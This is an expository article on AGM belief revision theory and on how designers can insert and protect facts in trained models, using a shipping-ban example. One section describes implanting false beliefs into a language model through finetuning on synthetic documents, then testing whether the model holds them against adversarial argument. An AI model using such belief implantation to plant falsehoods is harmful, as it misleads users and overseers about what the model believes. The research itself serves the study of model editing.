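# Belief revision theory and protected facts in learned models

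## What does it mean to put a fact into a model that it may not give up?

Belief revision is the branch of logic and computer science that studies how an agent, such as a person, a database or a program, should change its beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the subject grew out of two lines of work. Computer scientists needed ways to update databases, and in 1979 Jon Doyle presented truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief. Philosophers, most notably Isaac Levi, were asking what rationality requires of someone who changes their mind. In 1985, *On the logic of theory change* by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the formal theory that still dominates the field, known as AGM after their initials.

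Designers of neural models now face a practical version of the same problem when they want to put a particular fact into a trained model and keep it there, while the rest of what the model holds stays consistent with it. Such a protected fact is contingent, meaning that it could have been false. Examples include a regulation, a dosage limit, or an event that happened after the model's training ended. AGM describes ideal reasoners who see every consequence of what they believe, and language models are not such reasoners. How far AGM's norms apply to them is an open question, and a case small enough to check by hand is useful for studying it.

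### The battery example

Take a model that decides how parcels travel. Three sentences matter to it:

- a: device A has a type L battery
- b: type L batteries are barred from air freight
- c: device A may go by air

There is also a rule: if a and b, then not c.

The model's beliefs include a, c and the rule, which together imply not-b, even if no one ever stated it. If type L batteries were barred, device A could not fly, which contradicts the model's belief that it can. Now the regulator bars type L batteries, and the designer has to insert b.

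Adding b and leaving the rest alone will not work, because a, b and the rule together imply that device A may not go by air, and the model still believes that it may. The model has to give up at least one of a, c and the rule, and logic alone does not settle which. The designer presumably wants it to give up c. But if the data sheet for device A were unreliable, it would be sensible to drop a, and if this shipper had an exemption, that would be a reason to drop the rule.

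### Belief sets, belief bases and three operations

A sentence follows logically from a set of sentences if it is true in every situation where all of them are true. Cn(A) is the set of all sentences that follow from A. A set is consistent if its members can all be true together. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if, then", the rule is (a ∧ b) → ¬c.

AGM represents an agent by a belief set, which is a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it, so that K = Cn(K). Nobody's beliefs are this complete, but Levi defended the idealization by arguing that a belief set lists what someone is committed to believing, and people regularly fall short of their commitments. Belief sets are also unwieldy. Three atomic sentences are enough to express 256 claims that differ in meaning, and the battery model's belief set contains 128 of them, including "either device A may go by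 air or type L batteries are barred". In all but the simplest cases a belief set contains infinitely many sentences, as Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) note in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, so no program can store one as it stands.

The alternative is a belief base, a set of explicitly held sentences from which the agent derives its other beliefs. The belief bases {a, c, rule} and {a, ¬b, c} generate the same belief set. The first yields ¬b, as above, and the second yields the rule, because a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true in classical logic.

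The two bases change differently when b is added. The first has to lose a, c or the rule. The second has to lose only ¬b, which leaves the model holding a, b and c, so it believes that the batteries are barred but still ships the device by air. The second base contained the rule only as a consequence of ¬b, so removing ¬b removed the rule too. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with two observers of a parliamentary vote who agree on everything until one piece of news leads them to opposite conclusions. This is a concern for anyone who inserts facts into models, because no plain question about a, b, c or the rule would distinguish the two bases before b is added.

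(The word "base" also has a looser use. Falakh and colleagues apply it to any way of writing down an agent's beliefs, and on the standard postulates for that use two bases with the same meaning must always change in the same way.)

The theory has three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough else that p no longer follows. It adds nothing, so the agent does not come to believe ¬p.
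- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Expanding the battery model by b would be a disaster. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the model would believe that device A may fly, that it may not, and that it is made of cheese. Revision avoids this by clearing the ground first, and a formula known as the Levi identity defines it that way:

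K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To come to believe b, a reasoner first stops believing ¬b, a step called contraction, and then adds b. The second step is mechanical. The hard choice, which of a, c and the rule to give up, is made entirely during contraction.

### The eight postulates

AGM lays down conditions, called postulates, that every rational revision must meet, but it does not single out one correct revision. Falakh and colleagues reduce the postulates to three principles, in order of priority: believe the new information, avoid contradictions, and otherwise keep what you had. In the full list of eight below, p and q are any sentences. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) gives the same eight.

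| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| 2. Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information. |
| 3. Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the input, and what follows from them together. |
| 4. Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K ∗ p | If the input conflicts with nothing, the agent gives nothing up. |
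| 5. Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a self-contradictory input can make the beliefs contradictory. |
| 6. Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| 7. Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by "p and q" gives nothing that revising by p and then adding q would not give. |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs that result from p, revising by "p and q" gives all of what revising by p and then adding q would give. |

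Success requires the battery model to contain b. Consistency means that a, c and the rule cannot all stay, and Closure requires the model to contain the consequences of whichever ones do. Inclusion and Vacuity, the two postulates that sound most like a demand for small changes, do not constrain this revision. K + b is contradictory and so contains every sentence, so Inclusion excludes nothing, and Vacuity applies only where there is no conflict. Superexpansion and Subexpansion compare one revision with another. For instance, if the model still contains a after revision by b, then revising by "b and a" together must give exactly the same beliefs as revising by b alone.

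The AGM postulates do surprisingly little to protect the model's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an operation that satisfies them even though it discards all the old beliefs whenever the input conflicts with them, keeping only the input and its consequences. By this standard, a model could rationally forget the capital of France because it learned a fact about type L batteries that conflicted with its old beliefs. Later theorists added conditions of relevance to rule out such cases.

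The postulates are norms for how beliefs should be revised. In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) holds that people or programs that revise their beliefs in some other way are irrational, and that such counterexamples do not refute the postulates. Not everyone will go that far, and the Success postulate in particular has long had critics. Still, because the postulates are norms, an experiment in which a language model breaks one does not refute the theory. Either the model is defective or the norm was never suited to it, and deciding which takes further argument.

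### Ranking possible worlds

An equivalent and easier way to think of an agent's beliefs is as the set of possible worlds they leave open. A possible world makes every atomic sentence either true or false, so a, b and c give eight worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in all the open worlds. The battery model's beliefs leave open only the world in which a and c are true and b is false.

Now rank all the worlds by plausibility, allowing ties, with the worlds that fit the current beliefs in first place. To revise by p, look only at the worlds where p is true and pick out the most plausible. The new beliefs are whatever holds in all of those. In symbols, with [p] for the set of worlds where p is true and ≤ for the ranking that belongs to K:

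[K ∗ p] = min([p], ≤)

In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that, for a language with finitely many atomic sentences, this recipe and the eight postulates come to the same thing. Every such ranking produces a revision that satisfies all eight, and every revision that satisfies all eight comes from some ranking. (Adam Grove had drawn a similar picture in 1988, with concentric spheres of worlds around the current beliefs.)

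For the battery model, b is true in four worlds:

| World | What the model gives up | Atomic sentences changed |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | the rule | 1 |
| a, b, not c | c | 2 |
| not a, b, c | a | 2 |
| not a, b, not c | a and c | 3 |

The postulates allow any of these rows to come first, alone or tied with others, so there are fifteen permissible outcomes. If the second and third rows tie for first, for example, the model believes b and the rule. It also believes that either the battery label or the flight permission is wrong, but has no belief about which.

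The last column shows how a minimal change can leave b with no effect. A well-known method due to Dalal ranks worlds by Hamming distance, the number of atomic sentences on which a world differs from what the agent believed before. This seems the plainest reading of "change as little as you can", and it selects the first row. There the model accepts that type L batteries are barred but still believes that device A has one and may fly. It gives up the rule, which was the only connection between the new fact and any decision about freight. A designer who wants b to have an effect therefore has to protect the rule as well, and make sure the model holds a more firmly than c.

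With the second row ranked first, the Levi identity gives the result the designer wants. Contraction by ¬b makes the most plausible world in which b is true possible again, alongside the world the model started with. At this stage the model's beliefs still include a and the rule, and they imply that exactly one of b and c is true. Adding b rules out the original world, and ¬c follows.

None of this explains where the ranking comes from. Theorists often rank sentences instead of worlds, by how reluctantly the agent gives them up (epistemic entrenchment), but that ranking also has to come from somewhere. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) count this among the field's practical gaps. They say the theory requires a preference structure but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. The gap is wider for a trained model because nobody wrote a ranking for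 it. If the model has anything like one, the evidence is in which beliefs it gives up.

### Neural models and four ways to insert a fact

A neural model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Layers of these units feed into one another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the desired ones. A language model is a neural model trained this way to predict text.

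*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes a language model as encoding facts implicitly, spread over large matrices of weights, rather than as a list of sentences. Some small networks can still be described in logic. Aravanis shows that a collection of belief sets can express what a network does when all its inputs and outputs are binary. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) summarizes a belief-change operation that Coste-Marquis and Marquis defined for classifiers in the form of logical circuits. For a large language model, "the model believes b" is shorthand for a pattern in its answers and actions, perhaps supported by measurements of its internal activity.

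There are four main ways to insert a fact:

- By prompt: the designer writes the fact into the text that the model reads before it answers.
- By weight editing: an algorithm makes a small targeted change to the parameters that seem to carry one stored fact.
- By further training on documents: the model trains on many texts that treat the fact as true.
- By a rule layer outside the network: an ordinary program checks the model's output against the rule, or overrides it.

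Companies and researchers use all four. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of its language models, states that the company suspended access to two newer models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1. The model "knows about them only from this notice" because its training data end earlier. The instructions direct it to confirm the events when asked and to look for newer information where it can, so this fact is accepted but not protected.

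Of the four methods, weight editing is meant to be the most targeted. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that any change to the parameters inevitably affects other knowledge stored in the model. If so, we should expect weight editing to have trouble meeting the relevance conditions that theorists added to AGM.

Training on documents takes more work. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write academic papers, news articles and textbook passages as if a false statement were true. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Anthropic uses the same technique to align its Claude models, with documents that fit the company's constitution for them.

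A rule layer does not change the network's weights. *EndoGov* (2026), an expert system that assigns endometrial cancer cases to risk groups, applies its hard rules when it makes a decision because, according to the paper, few patients fall under such rules and training examples would cover them poorly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) likewise bases its formal guarantees on symbolic checks rather than on any particular model, and acknowledges that its results are limited to what its rules cover. In the battery case, a rule layer could refuse every air booking for a device with a type L battery while the network still believed ¬b. A customer who asked the same model to plan a shipping strategy might then still get advice based on the old belief.

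### Accepted, reasoned from, kept

"The model has the fact" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to split protection into three requirements that can be tested separately.

The first is that the model accepts the fact. When asked whether type L batteries may travel by air, it answers no, however the question is phrased. In AGM terms, accepting the fact is Success, and giving the same answer when the question is rephrased is Extensionality.

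The model must also reason from the fact. If it is asked to book transport for device A, with no mention of the regulation, it should choose road or sea. Closure requires this, provided that a and the rule have survived the revision. Slocum and colleagues tested for this ability, which they called generality. One of the facts they implanted was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Besides asking about cakes directly, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Weight editing did badly on such tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs around it, which is roughly the problem that the base {a, ¬b, c} would lead us to expect.

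Finally, the model must keep the fact under pressure. The pressure may come from a customer who insists that the ban is a myth, an instruction to think again from first principles, or later training on other material. Slocum and colleagues told models outright that their training had contained something false, and had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, though they had used it readily in related tasks. So a model's use of a fact in related tasks is poor evidence that it will keep the fact under pressure.

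Classical AGM works against this last demand. It treats every new input as correct beyond doubt, and its Success postulate requires the model to believe each one. The model must therefore believe b when the designer inserts it. But if ¬b comes in later, Success requires the model to believe ¬b, and Consistency then requires it to give up b.

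## What must change when a new fact conflicts with old beliefs?

The AGM postulates allow fifteen ways to insert b into the battery model, so choosing one requires a criterion besides logic. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed choosing by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of sentences by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea was to give up beliefs with little explanatory power or informational value first. A law of nature explains far more than a single factual statement, so when the two conflict, the agent should usually keep the law.

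This advice solves only part of the problem for the designer of the battery model. The rule linking the battery, the ban and the flight permission is the closest thing to a law in the example, so it should outrank a and c. But a and c are both single facts about one device, and explanatory power gives no reason to rank one above the other.

### Five conditions on entrenchment

The formal theory does not settle which beliefs rank high. It lays down five conditions that any entrenchment ordering must meet, wherever the ordering comes from. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q" and p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". (The sign now compares sentences, where earlier it compared worlds.)

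| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The comparisons line up in one order. |
| Dominance | If q follows from p, then p ≤ q | A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent: p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Whatever the agent does not believe sits at the bottom. |
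| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths sit at the top. |

Under dominance, what follows from a belief is at least as entrenched as the belief itself. This is because of closure, which means that a belief set contains everything that follows from its members. For example, "device A has a type L battery" implies "device A has a battery". An agent can drop the claim about the type and still believe that there is a battery, but giving up the battery means dropping the type as well, so the consequence is never easier to give up than the belief that implies it.

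A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part. "p and q" implies both p and q, so by Dominance the conjunction is no more entrenched than either part. By Conjunctiveness, at least one part is no more entrenched than the conjunction. That part is therefore exactly as entrenched as the conjunction, and the other part is at least as entrenched.

A conclusion drawn from several premises is therefore at least as entrenched as the weakest premise. If a model's beliefs include a, b and the rule, "device A may not go by air" must be at least as entrenched as the weakest of those three.

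The first three conditions also make every pair of sentences comparable. By Conjunctiveness, at least one of p and q is no more entrenched than "p and q". By Dominance, "p and q" is no more entrenched than the other sentence. This is a strong requirement, because the battery model must rank the flight permission for device A against the capital of France, even if only as a tie.

Entrenchment also differs from probability. If twenty independent claims are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. But the conjunction of twenty equally entrenched beliefs is as entrenched as each one.

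### From an ordering to a contraction

Given an entrenchment ordering, this rule settles what remains after the agent gives up p:

q ∈ K ÷ p exactly when q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth

The clause about logical truths applies when the agent cannot give up p, in which case it keeps all its beliefs. The rest of the rule looks odd because it compares p with "p or q", when the agent could simply keep whatever is more entrenched than p.

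Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco investigated that simpler version, called severe withdrawal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its flaw with an example. A scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Any two sentences can be compared by entrenchment, so suppose the belief about Shakespeare is at most as entrenched as the one about the car. If she finds that the car is gone, the simpler rule requires her to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote the play as well, because that belief is no more entrenched than the one she is giving up.

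The "or" prevents this, as the ranking of possible worlds shows. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) sets out how this ranking is linked to the entrenchment of sentences. A sentence is more entrenched the further one must go down the ranking, starting from the most plausible world, to reach a world where it is false. "p or q" is false only where p and q are both false, so p < (p ∨ q) means that q is true in all of the most plausible worlds where p is false. In the most plausible worlds where the car is not there, Shakespeare still wrote *The Tempest*, so the scholar keeps that belief.

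Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that entrenchment orderings produce exactly the revisions that satisfy the AGM postulates. Ranking sentences therefore permits the same revisions as ranking worlds.

### The weakest of three beliefs

By the Levi identity, inserting b starts with a contraction by ¬b. The contraction rule then keeps an old belief q if ¬b < (¬b ∨ q). Since "not b, or q" means the same as "if b, then q", the test for each belief is whether the corresponding conditional is more entrenched than ¬b:

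- The model keeps a if ¬b < (b → a).
- It keeps c if ¬b < (b → c).
- It keeps the rule if ¬b < the rule. (Putting "if b" in front of the rule adds nothing, because the rule already has b as a condition.)

The conjunction of b → a, b → c and the rule is equivalent to ¬b. If b were true, the two conditionals would give a and c, which the rule forbids. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weakest part, so ¬b is as entrenched as the weakest of these three sentences. That sentence fails its test, and the model gives up the corresponding belief. If two or three tie for weakest, the model gives up all of the corresponding beliefs.

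So the designer gets the intended result, a and b with c gone, when the model holds b → c less firmly than both b → a and the rule. Holding a more firmly than c before learning b is not enough. Suppose the office that cleared device A for air freight had already checked it against a draft of the ban. Then if the ban is real, the clearance is good evidence that the device has some other type of battery. A model could be surer of the battery label than of the clearance and still give up the label on learning b, without breaking any of the five conditions. To predict what a model will give up, a tester would have to check what it predicts on the assumption that type L batteries are barred, because its present confidence in a and c could mislead.

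### Dalal's method

Somebody still has to supply the ordering, and it is large. With n atomic sentences there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and every consistent belief set needs its own ranking of them (Peppas, Williams and Antoniou, 2024, *Revision Operators with Compact Representations*). Three atoms give eight worlds and 255 consistent belief sets. With thirty atoms, a single ranking covers more than a billion worlds.

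The method that Mukesh Dalal published in 1988 avoids the problem by calculating the ranking. For two worlds w and r, let Diff(w, r) be the set of atoms on which they disagree. The distance from a belief set K to a world r is the smallest number of disagreements between r and any world that K leaves open:

D(K, r) = min { |Diff(w, r)| : w ∈ [K] }

Revision by p then selects the closest worlds in which p is true. The worlds consistent with K are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1 or more, so the distances give a ranking of the kind Katsuno and Mendelzon described. The method therefore satisfies all eight postulates. According to Peppas and colleagues, it is the only one of the few well-known ready-made methods that does.

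As the earlier table of worlds showed, if the designer inserts b alone, this method moves the battery model from (a, not b, c) to (a, b, c), and the model loses the rule. Inserting the rule first does not prevent this. The model already believes the rule, so revising by it leaves the belief set unchanged, and inserting b then removes the rule as before.

The revision has to take "b and the rule" as a single input. This excludes (a, b, c), and the next closest worlds, (a, b, not c) and (not a, b, c), tie at distance 2. The model no longer believes a or c, but it keeps the weaker old belief that at least one of them is true. Since b and the rule together exclude both being true, the model now believes that exactly one is true, but has no belief about which. Its beliefs therefore don't settle whether device A may go by air. A careful shipping agent might stop there and check the label, but a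 designer who already trusts the label wants the revised beliefs to rule out air shipment.

Dalal's method leaves ties because it gives a change in any atom the same weight. Peppas and colleagues generalize it by letting the user rank the atoms. Their method still compares worlds first by the number of changed atoms, and uses the ranking only when those numbers are equal. In their example, a circuit has two adders and a multiplier, all believed to work until a test shows that at least one has failed. Dalal's method narrows the failure to exactly one part but doesn't identify which. If the user ranks the multiplier lowest because multipliers are known to be less reliable, the generalized method identifies the multiplier as the broken part. Ranking a above c likewise breaks the tie in the battery model, so the revised beliefs drop c, keep a and imply that device A may not fly.

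However, ranking the atoms cannot preserve the rule when b is added alone, because the ranking never overrides the number of atoms changed. Giving each atom a numerical weight and adding up the weights of the changed atoms would not help either. Reaching (a, b, c) requires changing only b, while reaching (a, b, not c) requires changing both b and c, which gives a higher total for any positive weight on c. Any method that penalizes only changes to atoms will drop the rule here, because dropping it adds no penalty.

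### Full-meet revision

Dalal's method leaves most beliefs unchanged, but the AGM postulates do not require this. Full-meet revision, the operation mentioned earlier that discards every old belief after a conflict, comes from the 1985 AGM paper itself. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) calls it the drastic operator and describes Dalal's as more parsimonious.

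The original AGM construction shows why full-meet contraction removes so many beliefs. Contracting K by ¬b ("type L batteries are not barred") starts with the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬b, called remainders. The best remainders are selected, and only the beliefs they all share are kept. Full-meet contraction selects every remainder, so a belief survives only if every remainder contains it. Since K contains ¬b, it also contains every sentence that ¬b implies, including "if Paris is the capital of France, then type L batteries are not barred". Some remainder contains this conditional. That remainder cannot also contain "Paris is the capital of France", because the two sentences together imply ¬b, so full-meet contraction removes the belief about Paris.

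The same argument applies to every old belief that does not follow from b. After the revision, the model keeps only b and its consequences, so K ∗ b = Cn(b). Full-meet revision ranks the worlds consistent with K first and all other worlds equally below them. This is a legitimate ranking, so the revision satisfies all eight postulates. Aravanis reports that Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic".

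Selecting only one remainder has the opposite problem. That contraction adds a single world to those compatible with the model's beliefs, and only that world remains once b is added. The model therefore gains beliefs about matters unrelated to b. For example, if it had no belief about whether it will rain in Lyon tomorrow, learning about batteries would give it one. Sensible revisions lie between these extremes, but the postulates allow the whole range.

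### Parikh's relevance axiom

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed a further condition to rule out amnesia. He gave the example of his own beliefs about where his children were and about a forthcoming election in India. Finding out that he was wrong about the children should not change his beliefs about the election.

To make this exact, he defined when a belief set splits into separate subjects. It does so if two sentences x and y that have no atoms in common are enough to generate it, so that K = Cn(x, y). He proved that every belief set has a single finest split, which divides it into as many separate subjects as possible. The axiom, known as (P), covers an input p that uses only atoms from x's side of the split:

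K ∗ p = (Cn(x) ∗′ p) + y

Here ∗′ is a revision operation that applies only to x's side. The agent revises its beliefs on the subject p concerns, then adds back everything it believed on the other subject.

Whether two subjects are separate depends on what a person believes about them. Parikh imagines someone who believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and nothing else. If this person meets Susan and finds that she is not beautiful, he should still believe that Barbara is rich. But if he had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two subjects would be connected, and he might have to change his belief about Barbara too.

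Full-meet revision violates the axiom because it would discard the belief about Barbara in both cases. Parikh showed that other operations satisfy both the axiom and the first six postulates. He left out the last two postulates because he saw no strong intuitive reason for them. His example of such an operation keeps everything on the unaffected subjects but forgets everything on the affected one except the input and its consequences. The axiom therefore doesn't limit how much is lost on the affected subject.

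Later work, which Aravanis and colleagues summarize, showed that the axiom is consistent with all eight postulates and has two readings. On the weak reading, beliefs about other subjects must survive the revision. The strong reading adds that those beliefs must not influence how beliefs about the affected subject change. In the circuit example, the choice between blaming the multiplier and blaming the first adder could not then depend on whether the second adder works.

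Dalal's method satisfies the axiom on the weak reading. Peppas and colleagues proved this for their whole family of methods, which includes Dalal's as the one that ranks all atoms equally. When a belief set leaves only one world open, the result holds because changing an atom on an unrelated subject makes a world more distant without helping it satisfy the input, so the closest worlds never contain such a change.

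The axiom also has a practical advantage. Almeida and Casals describe exact AGM revision as infeasible for large applications because the computation is too hard in the worst case. Parikh points out that if a large belief set splits into many small subjects, a program only has to revise the few that the input concerns.

### When relevance costs the model its rule

Makinson and Kourousias call Parikh's criterion natural but debatable, and the battery model gives a reason to question it. The model's belief set is Cn(a, ¬b, c), which splits into three subjects with one atom each. The rule does not connect these subjects, because it already follows from ¬b. Since b concerns only one subject, the axiom requires the model to keep both a and c. The result is the world (a, b, c), in which the rule is false.

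The designer's preferred outcome, a and b without c, therefore violates the relevance axiom even on the weak reading. The axiom is meant to protect unrelated beliefs, but under it the flight permission counts as unrelated to the flight ban.

Entrenchment explains why this happens. Aravanis and colleagues showed that, for a belief set that settles every atom, the weak reading amounts to requiring that better-supported sentences be more entrenched. The conditional b → a has two independent supports among the model's beliefs, since it follows from ¬b alone and from a alone. Likewise, b → c follows from ¬b alone and from c alone. Both conditionals must therefore be more entrenched than ¬b, which has only itself for support. But ¬b is as entrenched as the weakest of the two conditionals and the rule, so the weakest must be the rule. The belief set does not record whether the designer wrote the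 rule down deliberately or the model merely inherited it from ¬b.

If the model believed only a and the rule, and had no settled belief about b or c, the rule would link b and c into one subject, and inserting b would give ¬c without any conflict. The problem arises because the model already had definite beliefs about everything.

Aravanis (2023) points out that the axiom constrains only belief sets that split into separate subjects. If an agent's beliefs connect all its atoms into one subject, the axiom places no limit on revision, so full-meet revision is permissible again. He proposes defining relevance for individual sentences instead.

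The choice of atomic sentences also matters. Parikh gives the example of his children, Vikram and Uma, going to a movie together. It may be natural to treat "Vikram is home if and only if Uma is home" as atomic, in place of "Vikram is home". Then, when Parikh finds Uma at home, he keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too.

The same move works for the battery model. We can replace c with the sentence e, "either type L batteries are barred or device A may go by air, but not both", which is true at the start. The atoms a, b and e can express everything that a, b and c could, and the belief set still splits into three subjects. If we now insert b, the axiom requires the model to keep a and e, and b and e together imply that device A may not go by air. The same beliefs, input and axiom now give the result the designer wanted.

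Whoever writes a logical database chooses its atoms, but nobody has chosen atoms for a trained network. Researchers who score an edit to a model's weights on "locality", meaning how well it preserves unrelated answers, therefore have to decide for themselves which answers are unrelated. In the battery case, an edit that changed the model's answer about device A's flight permission would fail the locality test in one vocabulary and pass it in the other.

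## Can the classical theory contain a fact that is never given up?

Suppose the designer has inserted the ban. The battery model's belief set now contains the battery label (a), the ban (b) and the rule, which together imply that device A may not go by air (¬c). A customer then writes that the ban is a myth. The designer wants the model to keep b whatever anyone tells it, but standard AGM theory does not allow a belief to be protected in this way.

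When the model is revised by ¬b, it must give up b, because Success requires it to accept ¬b and Consistency prevents it from holding both. The same is true of any contingent sentence in any belief set, because its negation is always consistent. Contraction has its own Success postulate, under which K ÷ p contains p only if p is a logical truth, so a request to stop believing b also removes it.

Maximality, the last of the entrenchment conditions, reserves the top rank for logical truths, but the designer could rank b and the rule just below them. If the customer then claims c, the model keeps b and the rule and gives up a. High entrenchment therefore protects b from inputs that contradict it only in combination with other beliefs. It does not protect b when the customer denies b directly, because the Levi identity then begins with a contraction by b, which removes b at any rank below the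 top.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the Success postulate object that an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. In *Revising the AGM Postulates*, Fermé (1999) jokes that anyone who rejects his alternative to Success is giving old information priority over new.

Theorists have proposed several repairs. To compare them, let P be the set of protected facts, here b and the rule, since b has no effect on shipping without the rule. Three of the eight possible worlds satisfy P:

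- (a, b, not c), which is what the model believes now
- (not a, b, c)
- (not a, b, not c)

The customer's claim, ¬b, is true in none of them.

### Making the protected facts part of the logic

AGM already protects logical truths, so one option is to count P among them. This means replacing Cn with a new consequence operation:

Cn_P(X) = Cn(P ∪ X)

AGM is not tied to one particular logic. It works with any consequence operation that meets six conditions, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, list. Cn_P meets all six because Cn does:

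- Inclusion (every premise is a consequence): X is part of P ∪ X, which is part of Cn(P ∪ X).
- Monotony (extra premises never remove a consequence): if X ⊆ Y, then P ∪ X ⊆ P ∪ Y, and Cn is monotone.
- Iteration (drawing consequences twice adds nothing): Cn(P ∪ X) already contains P, so adding P and closing again changes nothing.
- Supraclassicality (whatever follows classically still follows): Cn(X) ⊆ Cn(P ∪ X).
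- Compactness (each consequence needs only finitely many premises): a consequence of P ∪ X follows from finitely many of its members, of which only finitely many come from X.
- Deduction (if q follows from X together with p, then p → q follows from X): this holds for Cn with P ∪ X as the premises, which is what Cn_P requires.

The AGM theorems therefore still hold when the consequences of P are treated as logical truths. Every belief set then contains b, and no contraction removes it.

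A problem arises when the customer denies the ban. Under Cn_P, ¬b is a contradiction, because together with P it implies both b and ¬b. The Consistency postulate makes an exception for contradictory inputs, but Success does not. The model's revised belief set must therefore contain ¬b, and with it every sentence in the language, so the ban is kept only alongside its negation.

The closest published theory is Krister Segerberg's irrevocable revision, which Fermé describes. The agent has a belief set K, which includes a set V of irrevocable beliefs. Revising by the negation of anything in V makes K inconsistent, as above. But Segerberg also adds every new input to V. If the customer claims c, V comes to contain b, the rule and c, and therefore ¬a. If a warehouse worker then reads out the battery label, the model's beliefs become inconsistent. A designer would want to choose which inputs become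 irrevocable.

### Integrity constraints

Database designers use integrity constraints, conditions that the data must always satisfy. The simplest way to apply them to revision is to leave the logic unchanged and add P to every input, so the model revises by "p and P" instead of p. With the right ranking, b and the rule survive any input that is compatible with them. But "¬b and P" is a contradiction, so the customer's message again makes the model believe everything. The advantage over changing the logic is that the designer can alter P between revisions.

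Belief merging, which combines several sources into one consistent set of beliefs, uses constraints more safely. *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* (Schwind and Konieczny, 2020) states that the merged beliefs must imply the constraint and must be consistent if the constraint is. In merging, the customer's claim is one of the sources, and only P is the constraint.

One standard method considers the worlds that satisfy the constraint and picks those with the smallest total distance to the sources, where distance is the number of atomic sentences that must change. Suppose the two sources are the model's present beliefs and ¬b. The world (a, b, not c) is at distance 0 from the present beliefs and 1 from ¬b, for a total of 1. The other two worlds that satisfy the constraint have totals of 2 and 3, so the model's beliefs stay as they are.

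This method also makes the model slow to accept claims that P allows. If one customer claims c, staying at (a, b, not c) has a penalty of 1 and moving to (not a, b, c) has a penalty of 2, so the model stays. If three customers claim c, the penalty for staying rises to 3 and the penalty for moving is still 2. The model then believes that device A may fly and has no type L battery. Three customers have made it give up a correct battery label, though no number of customers could make it give up b. Schwind and Konieczny call such methods majority merging, because the model will accept any claim that the constraint allows if it is repeated enough times.

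### Screening inputs against a core

In 1997 David Makinson proposed checking each input before revising by it. His screened revision, as Fermé presents it, starts from a set A of potential core beliefs. If the input is consistent with A ∩ K, the core beliefs the agent holds, the agent revises by it while keeping all of A ∩ K. Otherwise the agent ignores the input. The customer's input ¬b conflicts with the core, so a, b, the rule and ¬c all stay in the battery model's belief set.

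The use of A ∩ K matters when the designer first inserts b. While the model believes ¬b, listing b in A has no effect, because b is not in K. The designer can insert b by an ordinary revision, and from then on no input can remove it. Hansson and colleagues also studied a version that screens against A itself, whether or not the agent believes it. In that version, putting b in the core of a model that believes ¬b would not insert b. The model would reject ¬b as an input but keep believing it, because rejecting an input leaves the old beliefs in place.

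*Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) applies the idea to belief bases. It splits each agent's base into a core that never changes and a mutable part that can, and its revision operator is inspired by screened revision. For the battery model, the core would contain b and the rule, and the mutable part would contain a. The split lets the designer write the rule down as something to keep, which the earlier base {a, ¬b, c} did not do.

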